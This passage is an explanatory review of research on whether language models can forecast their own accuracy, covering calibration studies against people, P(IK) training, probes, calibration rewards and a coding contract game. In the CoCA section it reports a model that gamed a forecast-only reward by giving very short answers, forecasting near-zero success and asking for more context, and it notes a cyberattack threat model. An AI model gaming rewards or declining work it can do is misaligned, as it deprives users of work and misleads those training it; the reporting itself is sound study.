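Before the game, people and ChatGPT both overestimated their scores by about 0.7 of a sketch, and Gemini overestimated its score by 9.1 sketches. The practice round made a good forecast possible with very little self-knowledge. Someone who can recognize 62% of the sketches will typically get three of the five practice ones right, and scaling that up to 20 gives a forecast of 12. The practice round also makes Gemini's forecasts look worse. If the practice sketches were as hard for it as the rest, about four runs in five would have begun with five wrong guesses, with the right answer shown after each. Gemini still predicted, on average, that it would recognize half of the sketches.

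Cash and colleagues also measured how far each forecast was from the score that followed. The average distance was 2.95 sketches for people and 1.47 for ChatGPT, so by this measure ChatGPT was better calibrated. However, 30 runs of ChatGPT are more like one person tested 30 times than like 30 people, and the researchers acknowledge that the runs are not independent in the way that different people are. ChatGPT's forecasts varied about half as much as people's, which keeps the average distance small if the typical forecast happens to be about right.

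A more demanding test is whether participants who forecast higher scores got them. The published averages, standard deviations and t-tests imply a correlation of about 0.30 for people and 0.27 for ChatGPT. With only 30 runs, ChatGPT's true correlation could easily be zero. Both correlations may also reflect how clearly the artists drew, since anyone who saw five clear practice sketches could expect the next 20 to be clear too. In the general trivia study, where everyone got the same questions, the same calculation gives no correlation above 0.1 for people or for any chatbot.

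### Estimates after the task

ChatGPT and Gemini both scored below their estimates in the drawing game, yet raised those estimates afterwards. People lowered theirs slightly, and the average distance between their estimates and scores fell from 2.95 to 2.36. In *The overconfidence of LLMs*, a Psychonomic Society podcast interview, Oppenheimer attributes the difference to experience, because people can remember which sketches felt hard, a cue he thinks chatbots lack. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article for the researchers' university, likewise reports that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations.

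The trivia studies don't support such a clear contrast. Each question had two possible answers. One was whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season (69 did). Guessing would give, on average, 11 correct answers out of 22 in the general quiz and 15 out of 30 in the university quiz, which covered topics such as bookstore prices and sports teams' grades at an unnamed university.

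| | General: forecast | Score | Afterwards | University: forecast | Score | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| Gemini | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

Claude Haiku's estimates moved significantly closer to its scores after both quizzes. People's estimates improved only marginally after the university quiz and not at all after the general quiz, when they estimated a score lower than guessing would produce. Claude Sonnet's estimates improved after the general quiz but got worse after the university quiz. Cash and colleagues note that Haiku was an exception, but it adjusted more reliably than people did on these two quizzes.

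When a chatbot's estimate rose, the conversation itself may have been part of the reason, because by the end of the drawing game it contained 20 of the model's own guesses. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models and found that they were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. A forecast made before the model has answered anything avoids this bias.

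The table also shows that ChatGPT forecast its score less accurately in other tasks than in the drawing game. It forecast about 66% in the drawing game and got 62%, but in the university quiz it forecast 76% and got 54%. Claude Sonnet was the only chatbot to forecast too low, and it did so in both quizzes.

### Confidence in single guesses

In the drawing game, participants' ratings of individual guesses had an AUROC of 0.79 for people, 0.76 for ChatGPT and 0.74 for Gemini. These scores are fairly good, but participants rated each guess after seeing the sketch and making the guess, and none forecast which of the 20 sketches they would get wrong, so the scores do not measure foresight.

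Gemini's score is also very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 0.85) because it rests on about 28 correct guesses out of 600. Pooling everyone's ratings may also have lowered the human score, since one person may say 60% where another who is equally confident says 80%. When Cash and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each participant and averaged the results, people scored 0.83 and ChatGPT 0.77, a significant difference.

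They had preregistered gamma for the Oscar and drawing studies, then replaced it with AUROC in response to reviewers, presumably because gamma handles ties poorly. An earlier poster by Cash and colleagues reports gammas of 0.05 to 0.24 for football and 0.52 to 0.60 for the drawings, with no significant differences between people and chatbots. For the Oscars, gamma was 0.61 for ChatGPT and 0.17 for both people and Gemini. The corresponding AUROCs were 0.75 for ChatGPT and 0.58 for the other two, so changing the measure did not change the ranking.

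The Oscar study also shows calibration without much resolution. Gemini picked 6.13 of the nine winners on average and estimated 6.13, but its confidence barely distinguished its right picks from its wrong ones. ChatGPT overestimated its total by 0.63, but its confidence distinguished right picks from wrong ones much better.

On the trivia quizzes, every AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.65. People's AUROC was 0.50 on the general quiz and 0.52 on the other, as expected when answers are hardly better than guesses.

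Cash and colleagues then averaged confidence for each of the 20 words in the drawing game. People's average confidence in a word correlated at 0.88 with ChatGPT's. Their success rates correlated at 0.87, and their overconfidence at 0.91. The sample of words is small, but the lower end of a 95% interval around 0.88 is still about 0.71. People's confidence could therefore have been used to predict which words ChatGPT would be confident about. The correlation could be explained by some words being harder to draw than others. On general trivia, the correlation between people's confidence and ChatGPT's was only 0.17, so the resemblance depends on the task.

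### Predicting what people will remember

Huff and Ulakci (2024), in *Judgment of Learning*, adapted the standard metamemory experiment so that the model had to predict people's memory instead of its own. They used 45 garden-path sentences, which lead the reader toward a wrong interpretation, such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house". Each one followed a sentence that either fit it ("Bill has chronic alcoholism") or didn't ("Bill likes to play golf"). In the human experiment, 78 people read 22 of these pairs and rated how memorable each garden-path sentence was from 1 to 10. They then saw a list that mixed those garden-path sentences with 22 new ones, and had to pick out the ones they had read.

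Three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, each rated the same sentences 100 times. The human participants were better at recognizing sentences they had rated higher, with a slope of 0.167 when the preceding sentence fit and 0.104 when it didn't. The slopes relating the models' ratings to human recognition ranged from 0.013 to 0.045, and none differed significantly from zero. Huff and Ulakci conclude that predicting memory item by item is a uniquely human ability.

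The experiment was too imprecise to show that the models did worse than people. All six intervals for the models include the corresponding human slope as well as zero. For example, GPT-4o's interval for fitting sentences runs from −0.159 to 0.248.

The comparison was also uneven. People who rated a sentence knew whether they had been paying attention and had worked out the grammar, and their ratings were compared with their own memory, while the model had only the sentences. A fairer human comparison would use one group's ratings to predict another group's memory. Koriat found that people can do this moderately well for word pairs.

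A more precise version of this experiment could show whether models know what makes a sentence memorable to people in general, but not whether they know their own limits, because no model took a memory test. A model with the sentences still in its context could look back at them. Huff and Ulakci restrict their findings to the model versions they used, all from the first half of 2024.

### Forecasts without answers

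*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* tested models' forecasts of their own scores, using separate prompts for forecasts and answers. In a method called answer-free confidence estimation, the model read ten exam questions and stated how many it could answer correctly. The study tested versions of Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o from the first half of 2024 on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level.

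The answer-free prompt is most usefully compared with a quiz-style prompt, in which the model answered the ten questions and then estimated its total. Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, expected calibration error fell from 24.7 points with the quiz prompt to 14.5 with the answer-free one for Llama, from 38.7 to 13.8 for Claude, and from 17.9 to 13.2 for GPT-4o. These averages are calculated from the individual results because the published table swaps Claude's averages with GPT-4o's. As a result, the paper reports a 58.4% reduction for GPT-4o compared with an ordinary confidence prompt. That was Claude's reduction, and GPT-4o's was 43%.

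Some of the improvement came from lower confidence overall. On college biology, where Llama and Claude answered about 90% of the questions correctly, the answer-free method made both underconfident. Llama's calibration error rose from 1.4 points with an ordinary confidence prompt to 17.1 with the answer-free one, and Claude's rose from 4.2 to 17.1. Their forecasts varied only slightly with difficulty. GPT-4o did better. Its error fell from 48.5 to 16.1 on expert chemistry and stayed at about 4 on college biology, so its forecasts must have tracked difficulty to some extent.

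GPT-4o also answered 100 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, it stated an average confidence of 87% and got 31% right. With the answer-free method, it forecast 25% and got 36% right. The gap between average forecast and success rate fell from 56 points to 11, a large improvement, though on a small sample. (The paper gives a calibration error of 6 points for the answer-free method, which can't be right because calibration error is never smaller than this gap.)

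A forecast of six correct answers out of ten doesn't identify which four questions the model will miss, so the method helps only in choosing between batches of questions. The human comparison is also looser than in Cash and colleagues' studies, because it used published results from 2008 and the original questions were not available.

The same researchers asked the models to play an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person before forecasting their scores. The models forecast higher scores as experts and lower ones as laypeople, but their actual accuracy hardly changed. So at least part of the forecast came from a stereotype of who was answering.

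### Overconfidence that grows with difficulty

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones. They call this the hard–easy effect. It can arise whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than success does, even without vanity or wishful thinking. Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of tasks and states 60% confidence for a typical one, but its confidence moves only half as far from 60% as its true chance of success does. On a task it has a 10% chance of completing, it will state 35%, which is 25 points too high. On one with a 90% chance, it will state 75%, which is 15 points too low. It still ranks every task correctly, so the effect harms calibration but not resolution.

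In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in 11 models. The newest were from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Across all the question sets, average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. Subtracting nine points from the confidence in every answer would make the two averages match, but it would increase the underconfidence on easy questions and leave much of the overconfidence on hard ones.

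Deciding which tasks count as hard is a common problem in such studies. Michael and colleagues avoided it with a test called LifeEval. The model is given a person's sex and an age they have already reached, predicts their age at death, and estimates the chance that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the actual chance, so difficulty does not depend on anyone's opinion. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual chance was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%. From the narrowest margin to the widest, confidence rose by 46 percentage points while the actual chance rose by 82.

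The effect was much weaker in the five models that Michael and colleagues classed as reasoning models. For every ten points of added difficulty, overconfidence grew by about 1.7 points in these models and by 7.3 in the other six. Some of the reasoning models had probably memorized the life tables. Their written reasoning showed strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. But the two Claude reasoning models showed almost none, and the effect was still weaker in them than in five of the six non-reasoning models, so memorization can't explain the whole advantage.

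All the models reasoned and chose an answer before stating their confidence, so LifeEval measures retrospective judgments. However, forecasts that models make without answering show the same pattern. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* reported this pattern in 2025, a year before Michael and colleagues described their finding as novel.

The size of the effect also depends on the model, because a hard test for one can be easy for another. On logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, GPT-4o got 36% right and stated 86% confidence, while o3 got 97% right and stated 82%. GPT-4o was less confident (79%) on a reading test where it got 93% right, a worse mismatch than the hard–easy effect alone would predict.

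*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) found a similar pattern among six models answering multiple-choice programming questions in 37 languages. The weaker models overestimated themselves, while the stronger ones were better calibrated or even underconfident. If all models state roughly the same confidence, the ones that fail most will be the most overconfident, whether or not they can predict their own failures. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that earlier work by Wen and colleagues found the human pattern only in larger models, while smaller ones were overconfident throughout.

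Models can also misjudge which problems are harder for them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage. Adding the passage lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, yet on average the models rated the versions with the passage as easier.

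## Models trained to predict their own accuracy

Most of the forecasts described so far came from models that had not been trained to make them. Such training is fairly simple because the labels come from the model's own results. Researchers have the model attempt many questions, count how often it succeeds at each, and train it to predict those success rates from the questions alone. This training makes the forecasts much better, but their accuracy on a new question depends heavily on how closely that question resembles the ones used in training.

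### The probability that I know

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran an influential early experiment of this kind, reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained models to estimate P(IK), the "probability that I know", meaning the chance that the model will answer a given question correctly.

The model first answered each TriviaQA question 30 times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", so the best prediction for the probability of "I know" was two-thirds. The researchers added a small extra output, called a value head, which gives one number after the question's last token, and trained it together with the rest of the model to predict the labels. They had also tried training the model to state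 a percentage in words, hoping that this would carry over better to new subjects, but early experiments showed no major gain.

P(IK) estimates a success rate, which is not quite the same as knowledge. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about 75% of the time if it picks numbers at random.

On new trivia questions, the largest model (52 billion parameters) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. It was then tested on other kinds of task and compared with a version trained on four kinds of task instead of one. Grade-school math was new to both versions.

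| Test questions | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Missing word in a story | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| Grade-school math | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

For these AUROCs, a question counts as known if the model answered it correctly in more than half of its samples. This removes much of the luck involved in a single attempt, so the AUROCs are probably higher than they would be if each question were sampled only once.

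Resolution carried over to new tasks better than calibration did. After training on trivia alone, the model ranked arithmetic problems very well, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as after training that included arithmetic. The ranking may have been easy, since the problems ranged from two-digit sums to four-digit ones. On the story task, the model gave low forecasts to almost everything, and its Brier score of 0.43 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%. Most of the errors on unfamiliar tasks were underestimates, so a user who relied on these forecasts would have withheld from the model a lot of work it could do. But on grade-school math, the version trained on four tasks was overconfident.

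The forecasts also rose when the model received useful text. Its forecast chance of correctly answering "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" was 18%. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the forecast to 78%, although the training had used only questions without added text. Across TriviaQA, adding a relevant article raised the average forecast, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer was easier to find.

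Hints had a similar effect on math problems. The model's forecast tended to rise as it was given more of a correct solution. Hints that led to a wrong answer produced lower forecasts than good hints, though still somewhat too high, and hints taken from a different problem lowered the forecasts. The forecasts therefore weren't just fixed ratings of each question's difficulty. But another reader could also have seen that the rodeo article contained the answer, so these results are not yet evidence of self-knowledge.

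Kadavath and colleagues tested for self-knowledge more directly with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. They used only trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Model A's forecasts of its own success averaged 46% on the 650 questions that only it answered correctly and 41% on the 826 that only B did. Model B's averaged 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. Each model's forecasts therefore reflected some information specific to that model, but the difference was only about six points. In a second test, they trained each model to predict the other's successes. Model A predicted B's successes slightly less well than B did (AUROC 0.85 against 0.87), and B predicted A's just as well as A did.

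### Accuracy and output consistency

Yax and colleagues investigated what models learn from this kind of training. They used ten open-weight models, each small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The models answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, so the researchers could read the probability a model gave each option without sampling answers. They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave the right option.

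The questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and a set of arithmetic problems that the researchers generated. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had a four-option and a ten-option version, while MedMCQA had only a four-option version. The researchers used about 90% of each set for training and held out whole topics for testing. The test topics were computer science, history and philosophy from MMLU-Pro; ophthalmology, physiology and skin from MedMCQA; and multiplication by a one-digit number from the arithmetic set.

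Before training, the models stated their chance of success as a percentage. On the test topics, these percentages had an average correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy. The researchers then added a linear probe, which turns the activity in the network's last layer into one number. They trained the probe to predict accuracy, together with a small set of extra weights that adjust the network itself. The probe's forecasts had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy and beat the stated percentages for every model on every version.

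Yax and colleagues point out that the two figures differ in format as well as training, because the first comes from the model's words and the second from a probe. Some of the improvement may come from the change of format, since probes can also find a signal in models without this training. A clean comparison is hard because an untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers. With the extra weights, the network can also no longer answer questions, so a user would need one copy of the model to forecast and another to do the work.

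To find out what the forecasts followed, the researchers compared them with output consistency as well as accuracy. Output consistency measures how strongly a model's answers concentrate on one option:

Output consistency = 1 − H ÷ log(M)

H = − sum over options of p × log(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gives an option, M is the number of options, and H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 1 when the model always picks the same option and 0 when it picks all of them equally often. The formula does not depend on which option is right.

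### Errors that a model makes reliably

Suppose a model answers two questions with four options each. On the first, it picks the right option 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. On the second, it picks one wrong option 97% of the time and each of the others, including the right one, 1% of the time. The entropy H is 0.168 for both questions and log(4) is 1.386, so output consistency, 1 − H/log(4), is 0.88 for both. Accuracy, however, is 97% on the first and 1% on the second. A forecast based only on consistency has to be the same for both questions. A forecast of 90% would be 7 points too low for the first and 89 points too high for the second.

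Yax and colleagues found this pattern on the academic and medical test topics. When they plotted Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts against its accuracy on the medical questions, the points formed a U. Forecasts were high where the model was nearly always right, lower where its accuracy was middling, and high again for many questions it nearly always got wrong. They never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, even though the model did worse than that when it consistently chose a wrong option. The forecasts correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81).

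On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's forecasts correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), so they did reflect errors that the model made consistently.

The researchers attribute the difference to distance from the training questions. One-digit multiplication is close to one-digit addition and two-digit multiplication, which were both in the training set, whereas philosophy is far from physics. They tested this by giving each trained model the test questions from all five versions. Forecasts from models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on academic and medical ones. Across individual questions, too, the less a question resembled the training questions, the closer the forecast tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49).

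The adjusted network may also have done well on arithmetic because it learned some arithmetic from its roughly 108,000 training problems, since the training target depends on which option is right. It could then have spotted the original model's errors by working out the answers better, without knowing anything more about the model. This seems less likely for the academic and medical questions, where learning facts about one topic helps little with another.

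The two signals also appeared at different times in training. On the academic and medical sets, forecasts tracked consistency early on. With more training, they matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but still tracked consistency on the test topics. In effect, the model had memorized how well it did on particular questions. On arithmetic, the forecasts began to track accuracy very early, and they did so on the test problems too.

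The probe may have found consistency only because it read the last layer, which determines the probabilities of the options and so makes consistency easy to calculate. To test this, Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe in the middle of the network. The average correlation between forecasts and accuracy fell to 0.55, but forecasts on academic and medical questions followed consistency just as before. On arithmetic, forecasts had followed accuracy more closely than consistency, and that difference almost disappeared.

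Some researchers compare consistency to first-person knowledge, because it comes from the model's own state and is available for any question. They compare learned accuracy to what an observer would know after watching the model take many tests. They also argue that a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one, in which case nothing inside the model would reveal the error.

Forecasts based on consistency can still be useful. They will identify many of a model's failures if the model is right about most of the things it answers consistently, and a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy is fairly high. They are least useful where the model has learned common misconceptions or outdated facts, because it will repeat those confidently. The experiments covered only small models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning, so they don't show whether a larger model that reasons first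 would have the same problem.

### Rating one question and choosing between two

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to express confidence in two ways. In the rating task, the model answered a question and then stated its confidence as a number between 0 and 1, which is a retrospective judgment. The choice task required a prospective judgment. The model read two questions, said which one it was more confident of answering correctly, and then answered both.

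The researchers based the training targets for both tasks on the consistency of the model's answers. The model answered each question ten times, and its consistency score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. For the choice task, the target was the question with the higher score. For ratings, the target was the success rate of all questions with the same score, plus a little random noise. On MMLU-Pro, for example, questions on which eight of the ten answers agreed might have a success rate of 35%, so the model would learn to state about 35% for them. This corrects the average overconfidence at each level of consistency, but a question the model consistently gets wrong has the same target as one it gets right equally consistently.

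Training on ratings greatly improved calibration on new questions from the same sets. On grade-school math, GPT-4.1-mini's expected calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The starting error was unusually large partly because the researchers had removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, which lowered the success rate from 46% on the full set to about 23% on the test questions.

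They then tested the models on three unfamiliar question sets, covering common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench). The AUROCs below are for GPT-4.1-mini. For choices between two questions, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the model chose the one it went on to answer correctly, counting only pairs in which it got one right and one wrong.

| Judgment | Test set | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on choices | Trained on both |
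|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Rating | Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Rating | Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Choice | Misconceptions | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Choice | Medicine | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Choice | Law | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Training on choices did not improve ratings on any of these sets. Training on ratings improved choices on the medical questions, but not significantly on the legal ones, and not at all on the misconception questions. It did not improve Llama's choices on any of the three sets. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn rating and choosing as separate routines that do not draw on a shared estimate of uncertainty.

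The experiment cannot fully support that conclusion, because the two tasks also differ in timing. The model can use the answer it has just written when it rates its confidence, but it has only the questions when it chooses. The lack of transfer may therefore reflect the difference between judging a written answer and predicting whether a future one will be correct. Asking for the rating before the answer would separate these explanations.

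Training on both tasks gave GPT-4.1-mini its best ratings on all three unfamiliar sets, though some of the benefit may have come from more varied training data. The benefit for choices was less clear. Even after training on choices, GPT-4.1-mini picked the right question in only 56% of the misconception pairs, where chance is 50%. The low scores on misconceptions fit the findings of Yax and colleagues, since a misconception is an error that a model makes consistently.

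### Rewards for calibrated forecasts

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to each question, a scoring rule rewards each one, and training makes the better-scoring responses more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a confident success. Damani and colleagues added a term for confidence in a method called RLCR. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives its formula:

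Reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

The reward is the answer's correctness, 1 or 0, minus the Brier score for that answer. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating p, the answer's true chance of being right. That expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model cannot gain by giving a worse answer whose failure is easier to predict. According to *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), Damani and colleagues proved that certain scoring rules reward accuracy and calibration together in this way.

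RLCR trains retrospective judgments, because the model states its confidence after reasoning to an answer. A related method by Stangel and colleagues also trains retrospective judgments. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a game in which the model bets on its own answer. Higher confidence brings a larger reward if the answer is right and a larger penalty if it is wrong.

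Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, reversed the order. In their method, called CoCA, the model writes a number first and then answers. For each question it produces a group of responses, and the reward for each forecast is:

Forecast reward = − (forecast − share of the group's answers that are correct)²

Under this rule alone, a model can get a perfect score by refusing every question and forecasting a 0% chance of success. Li and colleagues saw this behavior when they first trained a model to answer correctly and then rewarded only its forecasts. Its responses became very short, and on a simple vector problem it forecast a 0.3% chance of success and asked for more context. CoCA avoids this by training answering and forecasting at the same time, applying the forecast reward only to the forecast and a separate correctness reward only to the answer.

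Three sizes of Qwen2.5 were trained on math and tested on math, code and factual questions. The AUROCs below are for the 7-billion-parameter version. The other trained methods are a probe on the model's internal activity and a separate small model that predicted success from the question alone.

| Source of the forecast | Math | Code | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own words, untrained | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
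| Separate small model | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Probe | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| CoCA | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The separate model did better than CoCA on math, the subject used for training, which suggests that a model can judge how hard these problems are without being the one that answers them. CoCA did best on the two subjects not used in training. It also reduced expected calibration error from 0.52 to 0.10 on math and from 0.58 to 0.26 on facts. The math figures are noisy because two of the four tests behind them are competition exams with only 30 problems each. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.88 on math, well above the larger model.

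Li and colleagues also compared CoCA, which forecasts before answering, with RLCR, which forecasts afterward. RLCR had a higher AUROC on math (0.85 against 0.73), but CoCA's was slightly higher on code (0.74 against 0.67) and facts (0.70 against 0.67). Working through a math problem probably reveals more about whether the answer is right than recalling a fact does. CoCA's forecast took about 10 tokens on every subject, while RLCR's took about 840 on math because the model had to solve the problem first.

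*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* points out that rewarding a model's forecasts can only reinforce confidence values the model already produces at least occasionally. If it always outputs 90% or 95%, rewards can't teach it when 20% would be right.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applied calibration rewards to multi-step tasks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and at each step stated its chance of completing the task. The reward was based on comparing each forecast with the final outcome. The first forecast was almost prospective, because the model had written its first action but had not yet seen the result.

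Before training, that first forecast was nearly useless. When the model gave its single most likely response, its forecast was exactly 50% for all 64 tasks. Training with four versions of the reward raised the first forecast's AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, while a control run that rewarded only the correct format reached 0.57. The share of tasks the model completed stayed at about 20%, so an easier test does not explain the improvement.

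The forecasts improved because the model got better at predicting which tasks it would complete. When it attempted the same task several times, it could not predict at the first step which attempts would succeed. This is hardly a flaw in a forecast made before the work, since the attempts differ only in their first action at that point. In a second game, TextWorld, training did improve the model's ability to distinguish between attempts at the first step, so the first action may sometimes be informative.

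Calibration seemed to improve far more than resolution. Across all steps, expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. But only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the model's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement comes from the model learning how rarely it succeeds.

Scoring each forecast separately rewards this kind of general correction as well as telling tasks apart. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards that depend on several questions at once. With these added, removing the Brier reward for individual answers made little difference and sometimes helped.

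## Coding tasks that a model may accept or decline

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested models that had no special training in forecasting. In one experiment, they only asked models to forecast whether they would succeed at programming tasks. In another, they offered such tasks as paid work, which the model could accept or decline. They were partly interested in safety, because an agent carrying out a cyberattack risks detection whenever an action fails, so it is more dangerous if it can tell beforehand which actions will fail.

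### Forecasts on 1,140 Python tasks

The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems. Each problem describes what a function should do, what inputs it takes and which libraries it should import. The model writes the function and succeeds only if its code passes every test. According to *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), a task has 5.6 tests on average, which cover about 99% of the branches in the code.

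Barkan and colleagues showed the model a task, told it not to solve it, and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. The model had to reply with only a percentage. They gave it the task to solve in a separate prompt, so the forecast could not influence the attempt.

The forecasting prompt also warned that the model might have to solve the problem later, and that failing after predicting success would "lead to a very costly mistake". The researchers wanted careful forecasts without explicitly telling models to avoid overconfidence. But warning about only one kind of error gives a model a reason to forecast below its best estimate, so a neutral prompt would probably have produced more overconfidence.

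Even with the warning, every model was overconfident. The experiment covered Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. Most of the models had an AUROC above chance. Barkan and colleagues describe the scores as comparable to those that Cash and colleagues found for chatbots, although those chatbots were rating answers they had already given.

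The researchers then ranked the models in each family by their average score on four benchmarks. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with every step up in capability, and AUROC appeared to rise. The Llama and GPT families showed neither trend. However, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

The fall in Claude's overconfidence is weak evidence of better self-knowledge, because it could come simply from the models solving more of the tasks. BigCodeBench was one of the four benchmarks used to order the models. The rise in AUROC is better evidence, but it comes from a handful of models from one company.

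BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks, so the margin of error on an AUROC near chance is only about 0.03 if the model fails half of them. The quality of the tests is a bigger worry. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports an automated audit that flagged 646 of the tasks (57%) for at least one problem. Faulty tests, which can reject correct solutions, made up 29% of the problems, and weak tests, which can accept wrong ones, made up 20%. A model could hardly foresee either kind of error from the task description, so both pull AUROC toward 0.5. Faulty tests also exaggerate overconfidence, because a model that rightly expects to write correct code gets marked as having failed.

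### The contract game

In the second experiment, the model plays a software contractor. It receives nine contracts, one after another, each for a BigCodeBench task. A correct solution earns $1, an incorrect one costs $1, and declining costs nothing. For each contract, the model estimates its chance of success and then accepts or declines. If it accepts, it writes the code and is told whether the code passed. The earlier contracts stay in its context, so it can use its record when judging later ones.

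Half of the contracts were for tasks the model could solve. Barkan and colleagues used all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks and filled each one with tasks drawn at random. Each contract therefore had a 50% chance of being solvable whatever came before it, even after a run of failures.

A model that accepts everything wins $1 half the time and loses $1 half the time, so on average it earns nothing. A model with perfect foresight wins $1 on the solvable half and declines the rest, which averages $0.50 a contract, or $4.50 over all nine. In general:

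Profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

Declining contracts at random lowers both shares equally and earns nothing. To make money, a model has to decline unsolvable contracts more often than solvable ones.

Over the nine contracts, GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly, but its average forecast stayed far too high, it kept accepting contracts at about the same rate, and its profit remained close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less overconfident and much more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, as it would have with perfect foresight. Its profit rose, although its AUROC did not.

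An invented example shows how profit can rise without any improvement in AUROC. Suppose a model sees 100 solvable contracts and 100 unsolvable ones. It forecasts a 90% chance of success for 70 of the solvable contracts and 80% for the other 30. It forecasts 90% for 30 of the unsolvable contracts and 80% for the other 70. Its AUROC is 0.70, and it is overconfident by 35 percentage points on average.

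| Rule for accepting | Solvable accepted | Unsolvable accepted | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any forecast above 50% | 100 | 100 | $0 |
| Half of the contracts, at random | 50 | 50 | $0 |
| Only forecasts of 90% | 70 | 30 | $0.20 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 | 0 | $0.50 |

Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% can make the same worthless forecasts profitable. Sonnet 3.5 probably made a similar change. It could already distinguish solvable from unsolvable contracts to some extent, and it began to use that ability to decide which ones to accept.

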